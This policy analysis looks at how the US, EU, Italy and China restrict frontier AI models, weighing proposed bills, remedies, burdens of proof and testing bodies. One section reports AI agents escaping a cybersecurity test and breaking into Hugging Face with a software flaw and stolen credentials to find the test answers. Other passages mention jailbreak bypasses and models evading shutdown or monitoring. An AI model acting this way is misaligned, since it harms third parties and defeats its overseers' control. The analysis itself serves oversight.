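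On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot what personal data they collected and where they stored it. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante called this answer completely insufficient, ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation. The order had no fixed end date. It did little to restrict the use of DeepSeek's published weights, because someone who runs the R1 model on their own computer sends no data to the company.

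The Italian orders show that an authority can act within days and still publish its reasons. The Garante had an easier task than the Commerce Department, because anyone can read a privacy notice or see whether a website asks for a user's age, while a claim about a model's hacking ability has to be tested. Privacy law is also a poor tool for controlling dangerous models, because a company could comply with every rule on personal data and still sell a model that writes effective malware.

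### China's draft export thresholds

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. According to KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026), 23 of them concern AI. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), counts six AI technologies that China would ban from export and 17 that would need a licence.

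One of China's proposed bans covers AI that generates malicious code and alters it to avoid detection. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the ban applies only if the technology meets specified thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps find software flaws, which defenders also need, would require a licence if it met other benchmarks. China's proposal includes published performance figures for a dangerous ability, while the June order and the EU's Act do not. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a state media report, says the ministry's reason is the danger that criminals or other non-state groups could acquire such tools.

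The draft also restricts the core technology of large models, including their weights, source code and design. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes three thresholds, any one of which would be enough:

- training that used at least 10²⁶ operations
- at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model
- a "global leading" level of ability, meaning a place in the world's top ten

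No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four had passed the second threshold, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Developers choose how many parameters a model has, so they could stay just below the second threshold.

The third threshold is the vaguest. The draft refers to public evaluations by "mainstream" testing organisations and large industrial platforms, in China or abroad, but does not name any. These rankings often differ, and they can cover overall performance, a specialised ability, how often people use the model, training efficiency or safety. A fairly weak model could therefore need a licence because it is popular, and another model could need one because it ranked ninth in the world for safety.

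These thresholds measure size and commercial success better than danger. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at writing exploits in Anthropic's tests, but none of Zhipu's models exceeds 2 trillion parameters. ChinaTalk says the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property, which explains the thresholds better than fear of misuse does.

The draft's treatment of online access supports this reading. *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reproduces the commerce ministry's answers to questions about the draft. A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on computers abroad, though it could get automatic approval for its own overseas cloud. Foreigners could still use the model through an app, a website or a programming interface, because the technology would stay in China. The June order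 against Anthropic stopped this kind of use. China's approach protects the weights from copying but does little to stop a foreign criminal from misusing the model through an account, and the developer would have to detect that person.

The draft is lenient toward open models. It exempts AI technology that is already public, and the ministry promises to approve the publication of restricted technology automatically, more or less on request. This makes sense for a country whose developers have won users abroad by giving models away. It is backwards as a safety measure, because publication is the one kind of export that nobody can undo.

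### Who would judge, and what already applies

The catalogue changes are still a proposal. Public comments closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) described them as proposed on 3 December. The ministries have to settle the final scope before the new bans and licences take effect.

However, a temporary registration rule has applied since 16 October. A company must register a listed technology with the commerce ministry before exporting it, and must judge for itself whether the technology is on the list. Exports include selling the technology abroad, licensing it to a foreign user and transferring its owner to foreign control. The rule hasn't stopped exports so far. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a state media report of 22 October that DeepSeek and another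 developer, MiniMax, had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing.

Once the changes take effect, officials would decide on licences under China's existing technology export regulations. These give the commerce authorities 30 working days to review an application with the science authorities. A company can ask for administrative reconsideration or go to court, but Chinese courts are not independent of the Communist Party, so a challenge to a decision made on national security grounds would probably fail.

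Developers have already changed their products. In a November story carried by Business Standard, Ding and Anderson report that Tencent removed cyber functions from its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. The draft probably contributed to these decisions, but the companies had other reasons too. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Tencent's chief AI scientist also warned that models would soon be able to do real harm.

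### The procedures compared

| | US order of June 2026 | EU AI Act | Italian orders | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Risk of military intelligence use; no capability level | Systemic risk, defined in words | Privacy rules; no capability level | Size, computation, rankings and some cyber benchmarks |
| Independent testing | Not required | Commission may appoint outside experts | Not required | No testing body named for the top-ten rule |
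| Right of reply | Licence application after the order | Usually at least ten working days beforehand | DeepSeek questioned first; OpenAI replied after the order | Public comments on the draft; licence applications later |
| Time limit | None | None on a restriction | None fixed in advance | 30 working days for a licence decision |
| Appeal | Very narrow court review | EU General Court | Italian courts | Administrative reconsideration or Chinese courts |

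The EU offers developers the best protection, but its most useful safeguard, the independent test, is optional, so EU officials could still restrict a model before examining it. Under the Chinese draft, a developer would know more before release because it can count its model's parameters itself, although it cannot know how the model will rank on the day of export.

Italy's ChatGPT case is the only one of the three foreign examples in which a company restored its service by meeting a regulator's conditions. OpenAI could do so because the Garante had named specific faults and the repairs it required. A regulator that relied on the AI Act's definition of systemic risk would have to work out both during the case.

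## Rules for turning a finding into an order

A law that lets officials restrict a model on the basis of a test result needs rules on how sure they must be, when they have to warn the developer, which remedies they may choose, when an order expires and who hears an appeal. The export control statute that the Commerce Department used in June settles few of these points for a letter to a single company. On 3 August, a group of senators asked the administration how it would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk and how a company could challenge a restriction, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). Think tanks and members of Congress have proposed answers, but none had become law by the start of December 2026.

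### Remedies in order of severity

Rasser would match the remedy to the finding. A developer whose model had a narrow jailbreak would have to patch it and monitor use. If the model gave moderate help with misuse, the developer would have to narrow access and log more activity. A high-risk ability behind weak safeguards would lead to temporary restrictions, and only an acute national security threat would lead to an emergency order. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, lists more technical measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability, or moving customers to an earlier version.

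Together with the restrictions that governments have already used, these measures form a ladder.

| Remedy | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private deadline for a fix | A narrow bypass that exposes little | Outsiders cannot see whether officials treat companies equally |
| Closer monitoring and logging | A moderate bypass that the developer is repairing | It may detect misuse only after the harm |
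| Limits on speed or volume | Misuse that needs huge numbers of requests | A few dangerous answers still get through |
| Blocking one function | A danger confined to one kind of task | Legitimate users lose the function too |
| Approved users only | A dangerous ability whose safeguards have failed | Whoever writes the list can play favourites |
| Suspension for all customers | An acute threat with no narrower remedy | Everyone who built on the model loses it |
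| A halt to development and internal use | A model that acts outside its developer's control | The developer may need the model to study the fault |

The first step is common in software security, where researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Officials reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes. A filter is usually quicker to fix than a widely installed program, so a deadline of days or weeks would make more sense for a jailbreak. If Anthropic's account of the June bypass is right, a deadline and closer monitoring would probably have been enough.

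Companies also have less reason to hide problems if the government privately gives them a deadline to fix them. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, wants the government to give companies written notice and a chance to fix the problem before any shutdown.

Officials still need to be able to skip milder remedies, because some dangers could cause harm before a patch is ready. A law could let them start with a stricter remedy if they explain in writing why the milder ones would not be enough. That explanation would also give an appeal body specific reasons to check.

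### How sure officials need to be

Officials who hear of a dangerous jailbreak can weigh the cost of restricting the model, *C*, against the harm that a restriction would avert if the claim is true, *H*. If *p* is the probability that the claim is true, restricting pays when

*p* > *C* / *H*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the restriction would cause 10 units of harm and, if the claim is true, prevent 200. The limit is then 10/200, or 5%. If officials think the claim has a 20% chance of being true, the restriction would prevent an expected 40 units of harm, four times what it would cause. They should restrict the model at once, even though the claim is probably false.

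Suppose a quick test gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. Of 100 such claims, 20 are true and 80 are false. The test comes back negative for 2 of the true claims and 72 of the false ones, so it is negative 74% of the time. After a negative result, the chance that the claim is true is 2 in 74, or about 2.7%, which is below the 5% limit, so officials should lift the restriction. After a positive result, the chance is 18 in 26, or about 69%, and the restriction should stay.

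If the few days of testing account for 1 of the 10 units of cost, the average cost per claim of each policy is:

- 40 units if officials do nothing
- 10 units if they restrict the model and never test the claim
- about 7.3 units if they restrict the model, test the claim and follow the result

More than half of the 7.3 units comes from true claims that the test misses. A short provisional order is therefore easy to defend on weak evidence, because the government can soon correct a mistake. An indefinite order without a test is harder to defend, because about three-quarters of the time a quick test would have shown that the restriction was no longer worth keeping.

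The answer depends heavily on *H*. If attackers can get the same help from other models, a restriction might avert only 20 units of harm. The limit then rises to 50%, so a 20% chance would not justify even the first order. This is why the comparison with other public models mattered so much in June.

An official could also raise *H*. At 10,000 units the limit falls to 0.1%, and a negative test that leaves a 2.7% chance no longer justifies lifting the order. The test would have to be right about 99.6% of the time to bring the chance below the limit. Officials who estimate the harm only after a claim arrives can therefore justify almost any restriction. This would be harder if the government published a severity scale beforehand.

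One sensible rule would require less proof to issue a provisional order than to keep it in force. Officials might need only credible evidence to act for a few days, but would then have to show that the claim was more likely true than not. In the example, a 20% chance that the claim is true would be enough for the first order, and a 69% chance would be enough to continue it.

The higher burden is stricter than the calculation, which would keep the restriction at any probability above 5%. Its drawback is that the government would have to lift an order even if the claim behind it had a 30% chance of being true. But a long restriction does more damage than a short one, and officials themselves estimate both that damage and the harm the restriction is meant to prevent. Legislators might reasonably choose a lower burden for dangers that could kill thousands of people.

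### Written findings and deadlines

The Atlantic Council proposes public criteria for restricting a model already on the market, covering which abilities trigger a review, how severe a problem must be to count as an emergency, how much notice the company gets, and how it can appeal. Before suspending public access, the government would have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" and send it to the commerce and intelligence committees of both houses of Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

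The June order lasted 18 days, so the 30-day limit would not have shortened it. Requiring a written finding would have made more difference, because Lutnick would have had to describe the harm before sending his letter. If he had only the Amazon report and suspicions about China, he would have struggled to show harm already under way. Notice to Congress is a weaker check, since the most a committee can do is embarrass an official without lifting the order.

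Rasser would put the burden of proof on the government throughout. If a threat were credible and acute, testers would have 72 hours to check the claim before the government could issue a temporary order. Independent validation and a written determination would follow within 30 days, and the order would lapse if officials missed a deadline. Rasser answers the objection that nobody can examine a powerful model in 72 hours by saying that the testers would only be checking a specific claim against results they already had from a pre-release review.

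A three-day test addresses the concern about speed well, but the model would stay online during the test. In the invented example, restricting first is better if more than a fortieth of the harm would occur in those three days, because the expected harm during the test would then exceed 1 unit. If anyone can copy a jailbreak from a website, the government should probably be able to issue the order first and check the claim in the next 72 hours.

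Rasser also argues that Congress must create the emergency power as well as the tester. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit against the June order relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic and political importance. According to Rasser, the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February decision against the administration's emergency tariffs. If courts apply it to AI, they may strike down a restriction based on a general export statute, however good the evidence is.

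### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to a complete procedure. It would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if the model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute to the incident by helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

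The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why the danger was too urgent to wait. The developer would then have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within thirty days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to disclose the information behind the order and show that it is supported by "adequate evidence," a term the bill does not define.

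Under the bill, a provisional order would expire after 45 days at most. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, although the Secretary could renew it any number of times with a new finding each time. Every order would have to state what would end it, which Lutnick's June letter apparently did not do. An order could cover particular users, uses or ways of accessing the model. The Secretary would have to lift any part of an order no longer needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk, but would not have to choose the least restrictive remedy.

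A Secretary who published no testing methods could issue a final order without a test. The Secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment before making a finding only "if the Secretary has published methods" that bear on it, and the section on emergency orders does not require the Secretary to publish any.

Courts also could not hear an ordinary challenge to a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. A developer that requested a hearing on the first day might wait a month for the decision, so an order as short as the June one could end before a judge considered the evidence. A court could set aside a final order as arbitrary or unlawful, grounds that are much easier to prove than the *ultra vires* claim available under the export statute. Courts could hear constitutional challenges to the power itself at any time.

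The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But Commerce could cite the risk of foreign military intelligence use, as Lutnick's letter did, and argue that the procedure did not apply. Because the bill covers any action that rests "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, a developer could reply that the stated ground was a pretext. The developer would need evidence of the officials' actual reasons.

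The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves unclear whether the comparison with other models counts. It excludes information that people can already get in similar form, but only from "a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, so information from GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 would not qualify. But the definition also requires help with a weapon to be "not publicly available", and Anthropic could have argued that help from another company's public model is publicly available. Congress should resolve this before passing the bill, because the comparison could decide a case like the one in June.

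### The AI Kill Switch Act and the earlier draft

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Secretary use an emergency power only after a "covered incident". These incidents include a model sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal that nobody intended. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage also counts. A jailbreak that nobody had yet used for an attack would probably not count, so the June bypass would not have justified an order.

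The two bills differ on most of the procedure.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A present or impending catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred |
| Notice to the developer | Before a provisional order, unless too urgent | None required |
| Choice of remedy | Whole or partial restriction | Action proportionate to the incident |
| Expiry | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | None |
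| First appeal | Hearing at the Commerce Department | Petition to Homeland Security within 48 hours |
| Court review | After a final order | Petition within 60 days of the order |
| Notice to Congress | Within 3 days | A report with no deadline |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

The Homeland Security Secretary would have five days to answer a petition, and the order would stay in force during that time. Failure to answer would count as a refusal. Because the bill sets no expiry date for the order, a company that lost its appeal would depend on the Secretary to lift it, even after fixing the fault.

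The bill's definition of a covered company could also exempt new models by accident. The company must have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the specific model, a model released in 2026 would not qualify until 2027 at the earliest. Homeland Security could read the phrase more broadly, to cover a service such as ChatGPT that continues from one model to the next. The bill also requires the department to update the definitions every year.

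Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a third text on 4 June, eight days before the order against Anthropic. They wanted comments on it before introducing a bill, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* lists the draft's main provisions for developers of the most powerful models as safety reports, outside audits and penalties of $1 million per violation. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the sponsors divided the draft up instead of introducing it as a single bill, and the safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which contains the emergency power.

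Members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, and neither had left committee by late November. Ted Lieu, the sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Trahan outlined changes to the FRONTIER Act on 19 November but had not released a new text. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that the changes would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. This would be useful because officials could then require a repair without first declaring a catastrophe imminent.

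Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. Lieu joins the House leadership in January, which improves his bill's prospects, but President Trump could still veto it.

### A test of the "ongoing harm" rule

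In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, broke out of a cybersecurity test and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The law firm Spencer Fane describes how the agents used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and got in with stolen credentials and a chain of exploits.

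The Atlantic Council's rule would not have let the government act in time. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Nobody knew which model was causing the harm while it was happening. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, and it told the public the next day. Officials would also have had to argue that an attack on one company was "broad" harm.

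Suspending public access would not have stopped the attack anyway, because it came from a test inside OpenAI. The Atlantic Council wrote its rule for products that the public already uses, where a high bar makes sense because a shutdown does the most damage. But even for those products, if someone published a jailbreak that let novices attack hospitals, officials would have to wait for the attacks to begin. A better rule would cover ongoing or imminent harm, and would require officials to identify the evidence that harm is imminent.

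The AI Kill Switch Act might not cover the intrusion either. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and this one began inside such a test. Homeland Security could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left by the time they reached Hugging Face. This seems the better reading, but a company facing a shutdown would dispute it. Congress could settle the question by extending the bill to any incident that affects a system outside the test.

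The FRONTIER Act fits the case best because it covers development and internal use and requires only a risk of harm. Under the Act, the Commerce Secretary could have ordered OpenAI on 21 July to stop similar tests until it had improved their isolation, while customers kept using GPT-5.6 Sol. The Secretary would have had to show that another escape could foreseeably cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. That is plausible for agents that attack outside companies unprompted, though the Hugging Face intrusion alone does not prove it.

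None of these rules could have stopped the attack, which lasted about three days. An order could only have prevented the next one, and officials depend on prompt reports to do that. The Kill Switch Act would give a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. European law may not have required a report. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident seems to cover property damage only if the property is physical, although it adds that the European Commission has recognised the problem.

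### Aircraft and medicines

US law allows officials to ground an aircraft or suspend a medicine without full proof. On 13 March 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, three days after the second of two crashes that killed 346 people in total. The FAA had not established the cause, but it acted because satellite data and evidence from the crash site suggested that the two flights had gone wrong in a similar way.

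The aviation statute lets the FAA issue an emergency order without notice, but the agency must then immediately begin a proceeding on the emergency. The statute sets no expiry date for these orders, and the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted about twenty months. The FAA lifted it after Boeing had redesigned the flight control software and the agency had published its technical requirements for repairs and pilot training.

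The US Health Secretary can suspend a drug's approval immediately if it poses an "imminent hazard to the public health". The manufacturer then gets prompt notice and a chance for an expedited hearing. Under the Food and Drug Administration's rules, such a hazard can exist before the expected injury has happened, so officials do not have to show ongoing harm.

The best-known use of this power was in 1977, against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. The Secretary gave doctors about 90 days to move patients to other treatments. An AI regulator could similarly let hospitals or banks that depend on a model keep using it for a fixed period after the public loses access.

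Both comparisons have limits. Regulators approve aircraft and medicines before sale, so they already have test data when an emergency begins. They can also count crashes and deaths, but an official who hears of a jailbreak may have to act before anyone has used it. Boeing could repair a specific fault, but an order restricting a model until it resists every jailbreak might never end.

The aviation rules on appeals are easier to copy. If the FAA suspends an airline's or manufacturer's certificate with immediate effect, the company has 48 hours to dispute that there is an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, must answer within five days. If the Board finds no emergency, it puts the order on hold while the appeal continues. The AI Kill Switch Act uses the same two deadlines but sends the petition to the Secretary who issued the order.

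## Who would test the models and who would decide

Restricting a model involves writing the standard, running the tests, making the decision and hearing the appeal. In June the Commerce Department had no capability standard, and its secretary both signed the order and lifted it. When Congress asked who had analysed the models, the head of BIS named another unit of the same department.

An organisation that does two of these jobs may have a reason to do one of them badly. A tester that also sets the pass mark can change it after seeing the score. An official who supervises the testers and makes the decision can ask for a convenient result or withhold an inconvenient one. An official who hears an appeal against their own order has to admit a mistake to correct it. The petition to Homeland Security in the AI Kill Switch Act has this last problem.

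Having four separate bodies write the standard, test the models, decide on restrictions and hear appeals would be slow and expensive, because few people can test these models well. Testers know what they can measure, so they can reasonably help write the standard, as long as they publish it before anyone applies it. It is more important that the body that decides on restrictions neither runs the tests nor hears the appeals.

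| Candidate | Legal power | Staff and money | Access to models | Main threat to independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | None to restrict a model | About $10 million a year and an acting director | Voluntary agreements | White House officials help to manage it |
| NSA | Determines which models the pre-release review covers | Large, with a classified budget | Voluntary, through that review | It belongs to the Pentagon, which has a legal dispute with Anthropic |
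| BIS | Can require an export licence | Export specialists | No testing agreements of its own | Its department also promotes American business |
| New agency | Whatever Congress grants | Would have to recruit | Congress could make it compulsory | Depends on who can dismiss its head |
| Licensed auditors | Could withdraw a certificate | Developers' fees | By contract | Developers choose and pay them |

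### The agencies that exist

Of the three, CAISI is the only existing agency whose main job is to test AI models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that its technical staff have a very good reputation in Washington, but that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to them. CAISI had only a peripheral part in the June decision, although it seems to have tested the model days before the model went offline. If so, the department probably had results from its own testers and acted on something else, though those tests may not have covered the Amazon bypass.

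CAISI depends on developers' goodwill for access to their models. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its existing testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argues that these voluntary agreements do not make CAISI independent of the industry, and notes that CAISI calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. A company that disliked CAISI's findings could presumably stop cooperating.

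CAISI's funding is a more immediate problem. It received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A loan from a federal technology fund brought the total to about $15 million. The think tank IFP estimates that even a minimal version of the centre needs $26 million a year. UK AISI has roughly eight times CAISI's annual allocation and more than three times its staff.

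The proposed increases vary widely. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) proposes raising CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, partly to promote American "marketplace dominance". That goal could conflict with CAISI's role as a tester, since it may have to recommend taking an American product off the market. Representative Obernolte's bill to give CAISI a permanent basis in law would provide $20 million a year, though he thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that CAISI struggles to recruit testers because companies pay much more.

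CAISI also lost two directors between April and July. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reports that Fall left after three months and that the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, took over as acting director. Fall's predecessor, Collin Burns, had been in the job for four days. The Washington Post reported that the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic.

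The White House has meanwhile become more involved in CAISI's work. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that around April Lutnick invited Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to manage the centre with him, and that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and report to them. In June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) had written to both men to ask about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. The new arrangement puts the testers under officials who take part in decisions about individual companies.

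The NSA has far more staff and money than CAISI, and its hackers are well qualified to judge whether a model would help an attacker. But its pre-release tests cover only cyber abilities, so another body would have to assess whether a model would help with biological weapons. The agency also breaks into foreign computers to collect intelligence, so it could use a model that finds software flaws for its own work. If the Washington Post's account is right, the NSA was pressing for export controls on Fable 5 before the model came out. Its expert evidence would be useful, but it should not be the only body testing a claim it has already made.

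BIS can restrict a model within hours but relies on others to find out what the model can do. The Commerce Department, which oversees BIS, is also under investigation for its handling of chip exports. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating a Singapore company, Megaspeed, for suspected chip smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. House Democrats are looking into whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. These allegations are unproven, but they would make any restriction easier to attack if Lutnick also controlled the evidence for it.

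### A new agency

Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency. The same process would apply to Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as to Anthropic. Rasser also wants adequate funding, a new legal power to impose emergency remedies, and protections to keep the agency from being controlled by the interests it is supposed to oversee.

The agency's main advantage over CAISI would be legal authority. Congress could require developers to give the agency access to their models and require officials to wait for its finding. Congress would also have to decide who uses the emergency power. If the agency both tested models and restricted them, developers would need an outside body to hear appeals, as airlines have in the National Transportation Safety Board.

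Recruitment would be the hardest part because the agency would need the same scarce experts that CAISI already struggles to hire. It would make sense to build the agency around CAISI's existing staff. A statute would not guarantee independence. If a president could remove the agency's head after four days, its testers would have much the same reason to worry about an unwelcome result as CAISI's testers do now.

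Lawmakers have discussed a less ambitious change, moving CAISI out of NIST. Transformer reports that Obernolte's bill calls for a study of the move, and that some members have considered placing it in the Department of Energy, War or State. They are concerned that the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety. The Energy Department has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The War Department would be an odd choice while it is in dispute with one of the main developers.

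### Licensed private auditors

Government could also license private organisations to examine developers. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the best-known design:

1. A government commission licenses several private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer may choose one of these bodies, which publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer against them once a year.
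3. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of the developer's models can no longer sue the developer in tort, the branch of law that covers injuries and losses.
4. The private body can withdraw this protection from a developer that breaks the standards. A reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developer loses it anyway.
5. The commission can revoke the licence of a negligent private body, which ends the protection for every developer that the body certified.

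The last rule is meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient auditor. If an auditor misses a serious fault at one company, its other clients lose their protection too, so each client has a reason to want the others audited properly. But if one auditor certified most of the leading developers, the commission might hesitate to revoke its licence, because careful companies would also lose their protection.

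The protection attracts developers only because it limits other people's ability to sue them. Ball defends it by comparing AI developers to telephone companies, which fraud victims cannot sue for carrying the calls. He adds that about half of the money paid out in tort cases goes on lawyers and other costs, and that without the protection, judges and juries who lack technical knowledge would write the first safety standards. The comparison is weaker for a hosted model, because its developer can often recognise a dangerous request and refuse it.

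In milder versions that Ball offers, the protection might apply only to incidents below a limit, such as $500 million in property damage, or courts might presume that a certified developer had been careful unless the victim proved otherwise. Even the full version leaves a developer liable for harm from its own use of a model, so OpenAI could still have faced claims over the Hugging Face attack, which began in one of its internal tests.

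Ball returned to the subject after the events of June in *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay posted by the Foundation for American Innovation. Like other critics, he regards the supposedly voluntary review as a licensing system, and he adds that even the administration does not seem to know what a company must do to pass. In passages quoted by Willison (2026), he argues that each week of delay is costly because developers earn much of their return on a model in the first few months, before competitors catch up. He also argues that investors would not build $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred approved customers.

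According to SmarterX, Ball proposes regulating AI companies instead of individual models. Government-certified auditors would check whether each company follows its own published safety framework. This would be quicker to start than the 2025 design because the frameworks already exist, but a company with a weak framework would pass more easily. Ball also has an interest in the outcome. The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* records him announcing that he was joining OpenAI to build a policy team.

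An annual audit would not have settled the dispute on 12 June, because officials needed to know whether one bypass exposed a dangerous ability, and they could not have learned that from a certificate issued the previous winter. An auditor already familiar with Anthropic's safeguards could have repeated the Amazon test quickly, but only if its contract covered emergencies and officials had agreed beforehand to accept its work.

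### State laws, the White House accord and embedded evaluators

State legislatures have taken up parts of this idea. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, resembled Ball's design. Under the bill, the state attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would give developers a defence against some claims for injury or property damage. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. As introduced, neither bill covered orders to take a model off the market. In Illinois, SB 315 provides for audits from 2028.

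In Congress, the draft Great American AI Act would have required CAISI to license and oversee private auditors. Developers would have needed a licensed auditor but could have ignored its recommendations. Trahan's planned changes to the FRONTIER Act include audits of AI systems that help build other AI systems.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026, also called the Joint Commitment, produces audits sooner but with fewer controls, since no public body licenses the auditors. According to CNA, the companies also agreed to announce, by the end of December, a process for ensuring that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That is a sensible response to the Hugging Face attack, but it has less to do with the June dispute, which was about what customers could get a model to do. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) notes that the administration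 has not explained how it will check that the companies keep their promises.

In September, Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could see internal tests and unreleased models, which outsiders with customer accounts cannot. This access could be valuable, since the Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased prototype. But the Associated Press points out that the companies can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them. American bank regulators also station examiners inside the largest banks, but the banks cannot remove them.

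These arrangements leave the government's role unclear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what government testing is for if companies set up their own evaluation systems and hire outsiders. One option is for auditors to do routine checks while government testers repeat the few tests whose results might lead to a restriction. A company's own auditor should not make the final decision on whether the government may restrict that company's product.

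### A written finding before any restriction

The Atlantic Council's plan divides the work among existing agencies. CAISI would review models, BIS could restrict a model only on the basis of a written finding from CAISI, and CISA, the civilian cyber agency, would supply information about threats. The Council prefers CAISI to the intelligence agencies as lead evaluator because a standards body working under public agreements is more transparent than an agency running classified tests.

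Under this rule, Lutnick could not have sent his letter based on a phone call. CAISI would have had to sign a description of the danger. If Anthropic is right that CAISI thought highly of Anthropic's safeguards, CAISI might well have declined. A finding would also have given Anthropic a specific claim to answer and a later court something to examine.

The weakness is that CAISI and BIS both answer to Lutnick. A secretary who wanted a restriction could pressure the unit that had to justify it, and Kratsios and Cairncross could do the same from the White House. Moving CAISI out of the department would help. Requiring it to send its findings to Congress and BIS at the same time, including findings of no serious danger, would also help, because officials could not quietly discard unwelcome ones.

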